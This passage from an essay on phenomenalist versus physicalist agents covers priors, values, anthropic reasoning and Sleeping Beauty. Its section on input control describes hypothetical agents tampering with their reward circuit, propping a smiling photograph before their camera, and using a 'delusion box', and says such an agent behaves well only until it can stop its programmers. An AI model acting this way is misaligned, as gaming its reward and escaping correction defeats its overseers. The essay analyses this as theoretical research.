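Kosoy and Appel also considered an AI that adopts a user's values in this restricted form. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, though they think something must already have gone terribly wrong if those are the only options. It might also create separate worlds for different users and ignore atrocities in one of them. They considered serious failures unlikely in practice but called for a more careful analysis.

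### Ogren's revision

Ogren presents a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. This version replaces the original bridge transform, which Ogren calls liberal, with a conservative one. The conservative transform first keeps only the weightings that leave as much open as possible about what programs output, then adds whatever else a valid hypothesis needs. In effect, it treats a program as not running unless something in the hypothesis requires it to be.

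When the lamp is always on, the new transform keeps only the triples that leave the program's output open. The agent can now be certain that the program isn't running. It can also use the intended losses in the table and prefer no experience to a green room.

Some connections between programs remain. If a hypothesis implies that one program runs only when another outputs 0, the universe must run at least part of the second program, because something physical depends on its output. An agent also can't be confident of an output that nothing in the universe has computed.

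Under the original transform, learning more only narrows down the possibilities, as it should. The revision loses this property, as Ogren shows with an example. Suppose there is only one possible physical state and one program, whose output may be 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing else concludes with certainty that the program isn't running. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes with certainty that the program is running. Under the original transform, the agent would start out unsure and then become certain.

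Ogren thinks the lack of a theory of learning is the largest remaining gap, since nobody has proved how well a physicalist agent of this kind would do as it gained experience. Kosoy still thinks an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. If she is right, the revised agent may be able to want some programs not to run but have no way to find out whether it has succeeded.

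The revision also gives selfish agents more ways to treat their copies, because the best-off copy no longer has to determine the loss. If red has a loss of 0 and green a loss of 1, an agent may now give "both" a loss of 1/2. The agent will then give the copying machine the same value as a phenomenalist who expects each room with a probability of 1/2, even though the agent has no such expectation.

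## If predictions agree, what do the two agents do differently?

When only one copy of an agent exists, a phenomenalist and a physicalist can agree about everything they would observe after any action. They may still want different things. In the earlier example, one agent wanted its pixel bright and the other wanted the lamp on. Both expect the same result from taping a flashlight to the lens, but only the pixel agent has a reason to do it.

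### Control of the input

Bensinger calls the pixel agent's kind of motivation "preference solipsism", meaning that everything the agent wants concerns its own inputs. AIXI is the standard example. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, such an agent treats its stream of perceptions as its universe and cares about the outside world only insofar as it helps predict that stream.

Bensinger expects an agent like this to take over its own reward signal. As it learns about its hardware, it discovers which circuit registers its rewards, and finds that tampering with the circuit brings rewards more reliably than working for them. He considers this a problem only for the people who hoped the agent would pursue something else. The agent itself makes no mistake, because tampering with the circuit achieves its aims, whereas dropping an anvil on its own computer might defeat them.

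In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) describes an agent that gets a reward whenever its video input shows smiling human faces. A capable enough agent will probably put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and make sure the photograph stays there. Its programmers could punish it for trying, but then it has a reason to behave well only until it finds a way to stop them. Soares also cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who ran an evolutionary search for a circuit that oscillates. The search turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

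The computer scientist Bill Hibbard discusses an idealized version of this problem, which he takes from Ring and Orseau. As Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes it, a "delusion box" lets an agent replace its inputs with any others it likes. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an agent with a box can give itself 1 at every step. Suppose it would average 0.7 by working honestly in a world with a box. We can favor honest work as much as possible by assuming that it pays the full 1 if there is no box, and that looking for a box that doesn't exist pays nothing. If p is the probability that the box exists, the agent still prefers the box when

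p > 0.7p + (1 − p),

which is true for any p above about 0.77. By exploring, the agent can become that confident.

Some agents that value their inputs would behave differently. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories of actions and inputs, where "continuous" means roughly that the very distant future makes little difference. Orseau designed an agent of this general kind that values surprising inputs. Hibbard reports an argument that it would not consistently use the delusion box, presumably because inputs it chose itself are not very surprising.

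An agent may also receive rewards in training without coming to want them. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by rewarding them, won't produce agents that mainly value the reward signal. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash, for example, may strengthen whatever computations made it look for trash. AIXI is different because it maximizes reward by definition.

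### Valuing something hidden

Hibbard bases his alternative on how he thinks about his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs in his mental model, not any current observation of them, so he has a reason to keep the model accurate. He proposes that an artificial agent should likewise learn a model of its environment and compute its utility from the model's state.

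One of his examples shows how much this can change an agent's behavior. A hidden switch is randomly set to on or off every four steps and stays as it is in between. At each step, the agent guesses the next setting. Its sensor displays the current setting, but the agent can override it and make it display anything.

Suppose the agent gets one point of utility whenever its guess matches the switch. If it leaves the sensor alone, it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. Permanently overriding the sensor would make it lose track of the switch and average 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

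Suppose another agent has the same model but gets its point when its guess matches the sensor's display. This agent can override the sensor, make it display the last guess, and score 1 every time. The two agents agree about how the switch works and what the sensor will display after any action.

Hibbard also asks whether an agent that values the switch might rewrite itself to value the display, since that would be easier to satisfy. He proves that it would not, provided it changes itself only for a strict improvement and the environment can't alter its program. The agent evaluates the change using its present utility function, and under that function it would lose utility by having to guess at a switch it can no longer see.

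However, the agent protects its sensor only because it needs information. If the switch followed a fixed cycle, the agent could learn the cycle once and then have no reason to protect the sensor. Hibbard argues from two small examples and doesn't prove in general that agents of this kind avoid deluding themselves.

### What the induced prior leaves out

The agents in these examples have the same beliefs but want different things. Two agents can also act differently when they want the same thing and make the same forecasts.

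In the two-world example, an agent that has seen red twice gives probability 4/5 to World 1 and 1/5 to World 2, the only world with a second observer. An alternative prior includes only worlds with a lone observer. It gives 5/6 to a world where that observer sees red twice and 1/6 to a world where the observer sees red and then green. This prior makes exactly the same forecasts as the original, but it gives zero probability to a second observer.

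Suppose the agent can send a package to the other observer, if there is one. The agent loses 1 unit of value by sending it, and the recipient gains 10. The agent cares about the recipient's gains as much as its own. Nobody will ever report whether the package arrived. With the original prior, sending it after "red, red" is worth 10 × 1/5 − 1, or 1, so the agent sends it. With the other prior, sending it is worth −1, so the agent keeps it.

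After "red, green" the disagreement is as large as possible. The original prior makes the agent certain that someone else exists, because only World 2 contains an observer who sees green, while the other prior makes it certain that nobody does. A third prior could give every lone observer a twin who sees the same lights:

| Prior over worlds | Green after red | Someone else exists, after "red, red" | Someone else exists, after "red, green" |
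|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Lone observers | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Observers with twins | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |

We can get any probability of a second observer between 0 and 1 by mixing the last two priors, without changing any forecast. The induced prior contains only the 5/6 and the 1/6, so we can't use it to calculate the probability that there is someone to help.

The agents in the table have the same utility function and expect the same observations, but they disagree about a fact that neither will observe. Both are physicalists, so this kind of difference isn't unique to the dispute with phenomenalists. But a phenomenalist with only the induced prior has no probability to use in deciding whether to send the package.

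A claim we can't test can still seem false rather than meaningless. An example is the claim that on a certain day in 2003, the particles at the center of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake. *The Fabric of Real Things* offers this as a counterexample to the reply some people would give, that a disagreement no observation could settle isn't about anything.

Such a claim can also matter to a decision. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines launching a spaceship toward a very distant group of galaxies. By the time it arrives and its passengers set up a colony, the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from coming back. Whether the launch is worthwhile depends on whether the ship continues to exist after we lose contact with it.

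A commenter on the post saw no point in arguing about this, since someone who thinks that nothing exists beyond our reach expects the same experiences as everyone else. Another commenter imagined a sealed box that tortures a person for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. He can't interact with the person in the box, just as he can't interact with the colonists, but he still strongly prefers that nobody be inside. The first commenter is right about experiences, but this example shows that people's choices can depend on more than what they expect to experience.

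### Reading the world from a program

A phenomenalist might get the missing probabilities by inspecting the programs behind its forecasts for lamps or other people. Hibbard gives a formula for an agent that relies on one program q:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z).

Here h is the history of actions and observations, and z is a possible history of the program's internal states. The agent finds the utility of each z together with h, weights it by the probability of z given h, and adds up the results. In the lamp example, the utility of a history is the probability that the lamp is on, given everything the agent has done and seen. Because the history includes the agent's actions, it knows if it has taped a flashlight to its lens.

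Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable program, so it can discard information it needs. After "red, red", World 1 is four times as probable as World 2. An agent that keeps only World 1 gives no weight to the second observer and never sends the package. To avoid this, it has to average over all the programs that fit its observations.

But averaging makes the agent depend on its prior. Suppose program A simulates a universe with one observer and program B simulates a universe with two, and they always make the same predictions. If B is 2 bits longer, it has a quarter of A's weight, so the agent gives a second observer a probability of 1/5. On another universal computer, B might be 8 bits shorter than A, and the probability would then be 99.6 percent. In the earlier example of the unopened door, one reasoner lost 500 bits when the door opened, which ended the disagreement. Here, no observation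 can favor one reasoner over the other, so the probability the agent gives to helping anyone will always depend on the choice of computer.

Yudkowsky's post offers a partial answer. He distinguishes between things implied by well-tested laws and things added to those laws without evidence. The laws imply that the spaceship still exists after it passes out of reach. A program that makes it vanish at that point needs an extra instruction, and if that instruction takes 30 bits, the program has about a billionth of the weight of one without it. A larger universe doesn't need a longer program, because the same laws can produce any number of galaxies.

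So an agent that reads its programs can have good reason to believe in the colony, as long as it accepts a preference for short programs. It has no such reason to believe in the second observer in the two-world example, because nothing it has seen supports a law that implies such a person. The 1/5 comes entirely from the prior probabilities of the two worlds and the even split within World 2. Yudkowsky advises leaving the prior probability unchanged for additions like this.

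### Finding the same thing in a new model

Once the agent has settled on a program, it still has to find the things it cares about inside that program. Soares asks how we would score an agent whose goal is to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms that each bond to four others. The agent's model is a program and a record of its inputs and actions, and nothing in the program is labeled "carbon". If the program simulates quantum mechanics, the things we call atoms may not even have sharp boundaries.

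Hibbard would give the agent descriptions to match against its model, such as a person's name, address and photographs. He accepts that a description might match nothing or several things, and that the agent may then fail. Designers can't avoid this problem just by training the agent to report what its model contains, because *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that feedback on behavior alone can't guarantee honest reports.

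The problem returns whenever the agent adopts a better model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal may no longer have a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. AIXI never has one, because its goal refers only to its reward input, which stays the same whatever model it uses. But de Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward is only a stand-in for them.

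De Blanc tried translating an agent's goal from an old model to a new one. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand, and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched for translations in both directions that would let each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. In the best of ten runs, each end of the old corridor matched the same end of the new one, and the new corridor's middle place corresponded about equally to the old corridor's two inner places. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end.

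This agrees with common sense, but de Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also relies on the two models having similar structures. If the old model contains a second observer and the new one doesn't, that observer may have no counterpart in the new model.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, found conditions that guarantee a translation. Suppose Alice and Bob have models that make the same predictions about two observations, and each uses some hidden variable to explain why the observations are related. Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever it is, only if hers meets two requirements:

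1. Once the value of the variable is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other.
2. Each observation is enough by itself to reveal the value of the variable.

The temperature of a gas roughly meets both requirements. It can be measured from either of two distant portions of the gas, and the portions are otherwise unrelated. The existence of a second observer in the two-world example fails the second requirement, because an agent that sees red twice still can't tell whether that observer exists.

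The theorem gives the phenomenalist some hope for things that leave many traces. If a camera and a thermometer each reveal whether the lamp is on, and their readings are otherwise unrelated, then any model that explains why the readings agree must contain the information about whether the lamp is on. But the model need not contain a lamp, because Wentworth and Lorell allow Bob to use one of the observations as his hidden variable. A program that stored only the camera's reading would therefore qualify. An agent that wants a real lamp to be on would still need its prior to choose between that program and one that simulates the room.

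### Values that experiments can inform

An agent could avoid these problems by caring only about differences that some experiment could reveal. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* develops this idea for agents that don't perceive their rewards directly. It starts with an agent that has two actions and always receives the same observation. Under one hypothesis the first action is always better, and under the other the second is, so the agent can never learn which hypothesis is true.

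The essay therefore attaches rewards to states that the agent could distinguish, at least statistically, by acting in various ways and observing the results. It proves that for any such continuous reward, some experiment gives an estimate that is right on average. Running the experiment may reduce the reward. In one example, an agent shapes scrap metal into paper clips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look sets off machinery that ruins them. The agent can open the shutter occasionally to learn which methods work, then leave it closed.

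Values of this kind have a meaning in every model, so the agent never faces an ontological crisis. They also remove the disagreement about the package. If two agents agree about what they would observe after any possible series of actions, and care only about differences that such observations could reveal, they must agree on the value of every plan, so the difference between 1/5 and 0 no longer affects what they do.

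But an agent with these values can't care about Yudkowsky's colony for its own sake, or about the person in the sealed box. It also has trouble with self-sacrifice. The essay describes a robot bodyguard that could save someone by blocking bullets with its own body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, its utility function assigns the same value whether the person escapes or dies. So whether two agents with matching forecasts can differ only in their values depends on whether it makes sense to care about things that no experiment could reveal.

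A phenomenalist can still copy the actions of a physicalist that does care about unseen things. The essay shows that replacing an unseen reward with its expected value, given the agent's history, leaves the expected utility of every plan unchanged. In the package example, sending the package has utility 1 after "red, red" and 9 after "red, green", and keeping it has utility 0. An agent with this utility function sends the package exactly when the original physicalist would, without any beliefs about a second observer. The 1/5 that was part of the physicalist's beliefs is now part of the phenomenalist's utility function, which counts sending the package after "red, red" as a gain of 1 even in World 1, where nobody is there to receive it.

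## Can a difference in prior be told apart from a difference in values?

Any probability can move from an agent's beliefs into its utility function, as the 1/5 did in the package example. Suppose an agent gives world A a probability of 0.9 and world B a probability of 0.1, and values a dollar at one unit of utility in either world. A bet that wins $10 in A and loses $10 in B is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8 units. Another agent gives each world a probability of 1/2, but values a dollar at 1.8 units in A and 0.2 units in B. To this agent the bet is worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 2, which is also 8. The two agents assign the same value to every other bet on these worlds too, so they always choose the same bets.

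In general, the expected utility of an action a is

Σ p(w) u(a, w) = Σ [k(w) p(w)] × [u(a, w) / k(w)],

where p(w) is the probability of world w and u(a, w) is the utility of taking action a in that world. The factors k(w) can be any positive numbers that leave the new probabilities summing to one.

The two agents keep making the same choices as they learn. When evidence rules out a world, both drop it and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Their expected utilities may then differ by a factor, but the factor is the same for every action, so it doesn't change which action either agent prefers.

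A phenomenalist can make this trade with observation sequences instead of worlds. In the two-world example, a reasoner that gives green a probability of 1/6 after red acts exactly like one that gives it 1/2 but cares five times as much about what happens if the light is red again. This is a problem for the equivalence thesis, which assumes there is a fact about what each reasoner predicts, separate from what it wants.

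### What an observer can learn from choices

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, and each prize has the same utility in every world, the choices maximize expected utility for exactly one probability distribution. An observer who knew that the utilities were the same in every world could therefore work out the agent's beliefs from its choices, but *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) explains that the choices can't show whether they are. If the utilities can differ between worlds, and no world has probability zero, the same choices fit any other distribution that gives every world some probability.

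Baccelli illustrates this with an example based on work by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990). Suppose an agent is equally willing to bet dollars on rain or against it. If a dollar is worth the same to the agent in both cases, the agent gives rain a probability of 1/2. Suppose also that a euro will be worth one dollar if it rains and two dollars if it doesn't. The agent is then indifferent between getting two euros if it rains and one euro if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a euro always has the same value will conclude that the agent gives rain a probability of 1/3.

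An observer can get around this with more information. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, builds on a method by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind that uses the agent's preferences under a hypothetical distribution. Suppose an agent is equally willing to bet dollars on rain or against it. We could ask how it would bet if the probability of rain were 1/2. If it would still be equally willing to bet either way, a dollar is worth the same to the agent with or without rain, and its real probability of rain is 1/2 too. But this relies on what the agent tells us about an imaginary situation.

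The observer could also let the agent influence the outcome. Suppose one action gives an event a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.8. The factors k(w) must then keep the probabilities summing to one under both actions, and only factors of exactly one do so. Many decision theorists think that beliefs can be recovered from choices only when the agent has this kind of influence. Baccelli argues that the influence isn't necessary if the agent departs from ordinary expected utility, for example by holding a set of distributions and planning for the worst of them. The factors must then keep the probabilities summing to one for every distribution in the set. Kosoy and Appel's agent also holds sets of distributions, but their weights may add up to less than one, which loosens the restriction again.

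Influence doesn't help much with the priors in this dispute, because an agent can influence whether an anvil falls on it but not which laws of physics hold.

Paying for accurate forecasts doesn't help either. Suppose someone pays the two agents from the opening example according to the logarithm of the probability they report for the true world. The agent that gives each world a probability of 1/2 values money nine times as much in A as in B, so it does best by reporting 0.9 for A. We can therefore infer from its report only the product of its probability for each world and the value it places on money there.

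### Weights as degrees of care

The bet on A and B comes from a mailing-list discussion between Wei Dai and Hal Finney. In *relevance of the real measure*, Dai (2001) supposes that both worlds exist, but that A has a "measure", or objective weight, of 0.9 and B has 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment gives a different result in each. The standard advice is to bet on A's result. Dai points out that this assumes people care about worlds in proportion to their measure. Someone who cares only about B could rationally refuse the bet, even if B had a measure of zero.

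Finney replied that measure is more than a label and that "you can't just choose whatever reality you like." In a theory where all possible universes exist, people's chances of experiencing an outcome are proportional to its measure. Someone who bets on B's result will therefore probably see A's result and lose $10, whatever they care about.

Dai accepted that Finney might be right about experience, but thought that utility should depend on the whole of reality. He argued that if people cared only about their own experiences, they would all rerun simulations of their favorites endlessly. But some people write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will never see. He added that in a single universe, people who cared only about unlikely outcomes would soon die out, but if all universes exist, they do well in the universes they care about, where people like Finney do badly. Finney answered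 that, by the definition of measure, each of us is still more likely to encounter the high-measure worlds.

He also imagined two simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants. Labeling one 0.9 and the other 0.1 would make no difference to anyone inside, but running the first nine times as often might make its inhabitants' experiences more likely. Dai objected that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the repetitions and had no obvious reason to care nine times as much about that world. Dai proposed abandoning objective measure and letting people choose how much to care about each universe. They would then use a theory of everything to work out how to act, given their choice. For example, people who adopted Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which favors worlds that are quick to compute, should act as if large-scale quantum computation were impossible.

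Finney's argument works only for someone who already accepts his connection between measure and experience. When he says that a person who bets on B will probably lose, he is weighting outcomes by measure, and Dai asks why anyone should do that. But Dai's proposal is also incomplete, because a person waiting for the result may want to know what they are about to see, and they can't learn that from a list of how much they care about each universe.

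In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai later set out four ways to interpret the weights on possible worlds:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the reasoner is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. People sometimes call this quantity "reality fluid".
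- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the reasoner cares about each one.

Dai's main worry about all four interpretations is that the weights seem arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but anyone who examined a Solomonoff-type prior could work out which universal computer its owner had chosen. Dai leans toward the last interpretation because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

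A commenter objected that creationists and atheists would then differ only in taste, and that people might as well adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which favors worlds where everything turns out the way they want. The reply was to ask whether the commenter would start buying lottery tickets after seeing a proof that all possible worlds are real, and to argue that if not, the commenter must already care more about simple worlds. The commenter thought this was a good point but saw a further question about what "I" would actually experience, since wishing for things had led only to the experience of failure in the past. This is close to Finney's objection.

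Dai later gave the last two interpretations separate names when applied to observer-moments. Under UDASSA, the weights measure how much each observer-moment exists, while under "UDT-UMC" (updateless decision theory with a universal measure of care), they measure how much the reasoner cares about each one. Under UDT-UMC, the simulated person needn't be indifferent between a thinner computer and a coin toss for survival, because they can decide that the computer's thickness doesn't matter.

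### Sleeping Beauty's chocolate

The Sleeping Beauty problem shows how values can affect a probability even when everyone agrees about the world. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug that makes her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, the probability she should give to heads is 1/2 under self-sampling, if only her own wakings are in the reference class, and 1/3 under self-indication.

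In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi tries to settle the question by asking which bets Beauty should accept. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can bet, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. She wins $2 once if the coin lands heads and loses $1 twice if it lands tails, so she breaks even on average. These odds correspond to a probability of 1/3 for heads.

Money is a poor measure of probability, however, because its value can depend on the outcome. For example, ten dollars buys very little after hyperinflation. Matolcsi therefore replaces money with an experience. At each waking, Beauty chooses between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece of chocolate if a fresh random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Her probability of heads is the p that makes her indifferent between the two.

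If eating two pieces is exactly twice as good as eating one, even when she forgets the first, the answer is again 1/3. But she might think that repeating an identical, forgotten pleasure adds nothing. She then cares only about her chance of eating chocolate at least once:

1. If she always bets on heads, this chance is 1/2.
2. If she always chooses the random number, she gets one try after heads, with a chance of p, and two tries after tails, with a chance of 1 − (1 − p)² that at least one succeeds.
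3. She is indifferent when 1/2 = p/2 + [1 − (1 − p)²]/2.
4. This simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0. The only solution below one is p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382.

If the second piece adds half as much value as the first, p is about 0.354. Matolcsi's intuition is also that the second piece adds something, but less than the first. The details of the lottery matter too, though the coin is fair in every version. If the researchers drew one random number and used it for both wakings, a Beauty who saw no value in repetition would be indifferent at 1/2.

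Matolcsi also considers bets where the prize is a happy planet that appears somewhere far away. For Sleeping Beauty, this gives 1/3 again. But if the bet is about whether we live in a simulation, it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation. He concludes that probabilities are useful for everyday questions such as whether it will rain, but for questions about copies and simulations he prefers to ask what decision someone has to make.

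### Linked decisions

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, does this in detail. At each waking, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she has to decide the highest price x she will pay. Armstrong lets her use the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, her own values, and the fact that she will decide the same way at every waking. She never needs a probability for which waking this is.

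Suppose she wants to raise as much money as possible for some cause. Tails brings the cause 2(1 − x), because she buys two coupons, and heads costs it x. The average over the coin toss is 1 − 3x/2, so she should pay anything up to 2/3 of a pound. If she instead cares about the average gain per waking, tails is worth only 1 − x. The average over the toss is then 1/2 − x, so she should pay at most 1/2 of a pound.

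Selfishness is ambiguous. In another version, heads creates either Beauty or an identical agent called Snow White, and tails creates both. Beauty may care only about her own body, so a world with only Snow White is worth nothing to her. Or she may identify with whichever agent exists after heads, since the two are psychologically identical.

| What Beauty cares about | Expected value of buying at price x | Highest price |
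|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| Average gain | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| Only her own body | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 2/3 |
| Herself, or whoever exists after heads | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |

We would expect someone who gives heads a probability of 1/3 to pay up to 2/3, and someone who gives it 1/2 to pay up to 1/2. An average altruist's highest price can also fall between these. If she includes one bystander in the average, it is 4/7, and it approaches 2/3 as she includes more. Armstrong compares this to the effect of changing the reference class in self-sampling.

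The same method reproduces both answers in the two-world example. Suppose that after seeing red, each observer can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the next light is green. Observers who want the largest total gain should pay up to £1/4, which matches the probability of green found earlier by weighting worlds by their observers. Those who want the largest average gain should pay up to £1/6, which matches the probability found by splitting each world's probability evenly.

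Armstrong argues that bets can't determine the correct probability, because they also depend on how agents treat the decisions of their copies. An evidential decision theorist considers what its choice indicates about its copies' choices, while a causal decision theorist considers only what its choice causes. If both want the largest total gain, they can make the same bets while assigning different probabilities to tails. The evidential reasoner gives tails a probability of 1/2 but expects to buy two coupons if the coin landed tails, so it pays up to 2/3 for each. The causal reasoner gives tails a probability of 2/3 and considers only one coupon, so it also pays up to 2/3.

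Armstrong uses self-confirming linkings to extend the theory to agents that aren't identical. A linking is a restriction on two agents' joint decisions, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. "We will both make the same choice" can be self-confirming, but "we will make opposite choices" can't be for identical agents, because they will choose alike even if they both believe it. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts such linkings with any other agent that would do the same. It then maximizes expected utility, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

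The theory therefore moves only part of the physicalist's prior into values. It replaces the rule for locating oneself in a world with an account of whom the agent cares about and which decisions are linked. It still assigns probabilities to the worlds, including 1/2 to each outcome of the coin toss.

### Matolcsi's allocation of care

Matolcsi goes further and replaces the probabilities of worlds too. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, the last post in his 2026 sequence, he calls his proposal Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. An agent has a collection of distributions over worlds and moments, and weights each distribution by how much it cares about it. The utility available from each distribution has an upper limit. The agent picks the action with the best total effect, including the effects of similar decisions by agents whose choices are linked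 to its own.

For example, an agent might give 2 percent of its care to all of space and time, with later moments counting slightly less. Filling the whole universe with joy would achieve the full 2 percent. Learning that there are a hundred times as many stars wouldn't raise that limit, so no single possibility can outweigh all the others just by being enormous.

Matolcsi rejects the idea, which he attributes to Scott Garrabrant, that people should care about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity. He gives such worlds only about 0.1 percent of his initial care. The rest goes to worlds that he weights by qualities such as beauty or drama. He still ends up acting much like an ordinary believer in physics, for the following reason:

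1. The world he observes appears to follow simple laws. His actions here can directly affect the 0.1 percent of his care that goes to simple worlds.
2. They could affect the dramatic worlds only in some roundabout way. Perhaps a god in a very dramatic world has created a simple one to find worthy heirs.
3. He gives such stories a weight of about 0.1 percent, and cuts this to a quarter because they are so contrived. They therefore account for about 0.025 percent of his total care.
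4. Of the 0.125 percent that he can affect, four-fifths belongs to simple worlds.

After considering how little he knows about pleasing such gods, he raises the share of simple worlds to about 99 percent. He admits that the numbers are made up.

This resembles learning, although Matolcsi doesn't describe it as a change in belief. When someone asked in the comments what he is updating, he answered that he follows a single policy, such as "get a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons". Seeing no dragons only determines which part of the policy he follows.

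The proposal gives unusual odds in a version of the presumptuous philosopher's problem. Theories A and B both imply a million worlds, each with a different value of some physical constant. All the worlds can support life under A, but only one can under B, and B doesn't specify which. Scientists initially find the theories equally plausible. Self-indication makes B about a million times less likely than A. Matolcsi also cares separately about how well life goes if B is true, so he would bet on B as if its probability were about 8.3 percent. If B had correctly predicted the constant in our world, he would be almost certain of B, while self-indication would give B a probability of only 1/2.

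These answers may be more intuitive, but they depend on weights that Matolcsi chose himself. He sees this as a major drawback, because he could keep adjusting the weights until he got the answer he wanted. A forecaster who did that would eventually make bad predictions, but no observation could show that Matolcsi had cared about the wrong worlds.

### Beliefs that are not bets

Joe Carlsmith, who criticized UDASSA's locating rules, also doubts that credences, or degrees of belief, are just dispositions to bet. Suppose Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 but demands $2 for heads against $1 for tails, because she knows that she would lose twice after tails. She can make that bet and still expect to see heads as often as tails when she leaves the room. Her odds reflect how many times she will bet, so they don't have to match her expectation. Carlsmith also distinguishes believing that a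 dog exists from loving it, and when he wonders whether the universe contains many copies of him, he thinks he is asking what is true, not which policy would have the best results.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* similarly suggests that beliefs about one's location may be basic, and that principles of good reasoning can justify them without appeal to betting. On this view, if an agent's beliefs lead it to accept a series of losing bets, it may have a reason to commit in advance to refusing them, but this doesn't make the beliefs false. In *realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott argues that two descriptions of an agent may imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. The two agents who bet alike on A and B could therefore have different minds, even though no bet would reveal the difference.

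Matolcsi replies that anticipation and surprise are also kinds of bet. Anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences, which is useful if the event happens and wasteful if it doesn't. Being surprised means finding that one has planned for the wrong outcome.

This doesn't seem to capture what either word means. A family may spend hours planning for a fire because a fire would be terrible, while thinking that one will almost certainly never happen. If it does happen, they will be astonished despite their planning. Someone who idly tosses a coin has made no plans for heads, but isn't surprised to see it. Time spent on planning depends on both probability and stakes, so we can't use it to separate the two, whereas surprise seems to depend mainly on probability.

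Evidence also seems to count against probabilities in a way that it doesn't count against care. If a forecaster gives a 0.9 probability every second that a light will be on, and sees darkness a thousand times in a row, the forecasts were bad. But an agent that cares mostly about worlds with light has made no mistake if it finds itself in a dark one, and has only learned that it can do little about what it cares about most.

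A defender of the caring view can answer that a bad record counts against future forecasts only for someone whose prior already expects the future to resemble the past. If all possible worlds are real, then for every record there is also a world where the opposite happens next, as Dai pointed out to Finney. This symmetry shows that experience alone can't justify a prior, which is true on every account of probability. It doesn't show that the forecaster's expectation of light was really a preference.

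### The equivalence thesis under each view

If probability is nothing more than its role in choice, the equivalence thesis is almost impossible to refute. Suppose a phenomenalist and a physicalist disagree about the next light, with one giving green a probability of 1/6 and the other 1/4. We can redescribe the second as also giving green 1/6, but caring more about what happens if the light is green. The two then agree in prediction and differ only in value. But we could equally well describe them as having the same values and different predictions, and either description would also work for two phenomenalists who disagree. The thesis would be true only by convention and would show nothing special about the two kinds of prior. The only real question would be whether the agents act differently.

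If credences are facts about a reasoner that its choices don't fully determine, the thesis is substantive. The evidential and causal reasoners who both pay 2/3 for Armstrong's coupon then disagree about the coin, and one of them may be wrong. Two agents that assign green probabilities of 1/6 and 1/4 have different expectations, no matter how similarly they behave. Two agents can also expect the same observations and want different things, as the thesis requires.

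Armstrong's view falls between these. It treats the probabilities of worlds as real, but the choice between counting observers and splitting each world's probability as a question of values. The thesis then keeps its ordinary meaning for an agent with no copies. If the agent has copies, 1/6 and 1/4 are no longer rival forecasts, so a phenomenalist and a physicalist who choose differently would be disagreeing about whose gains count.
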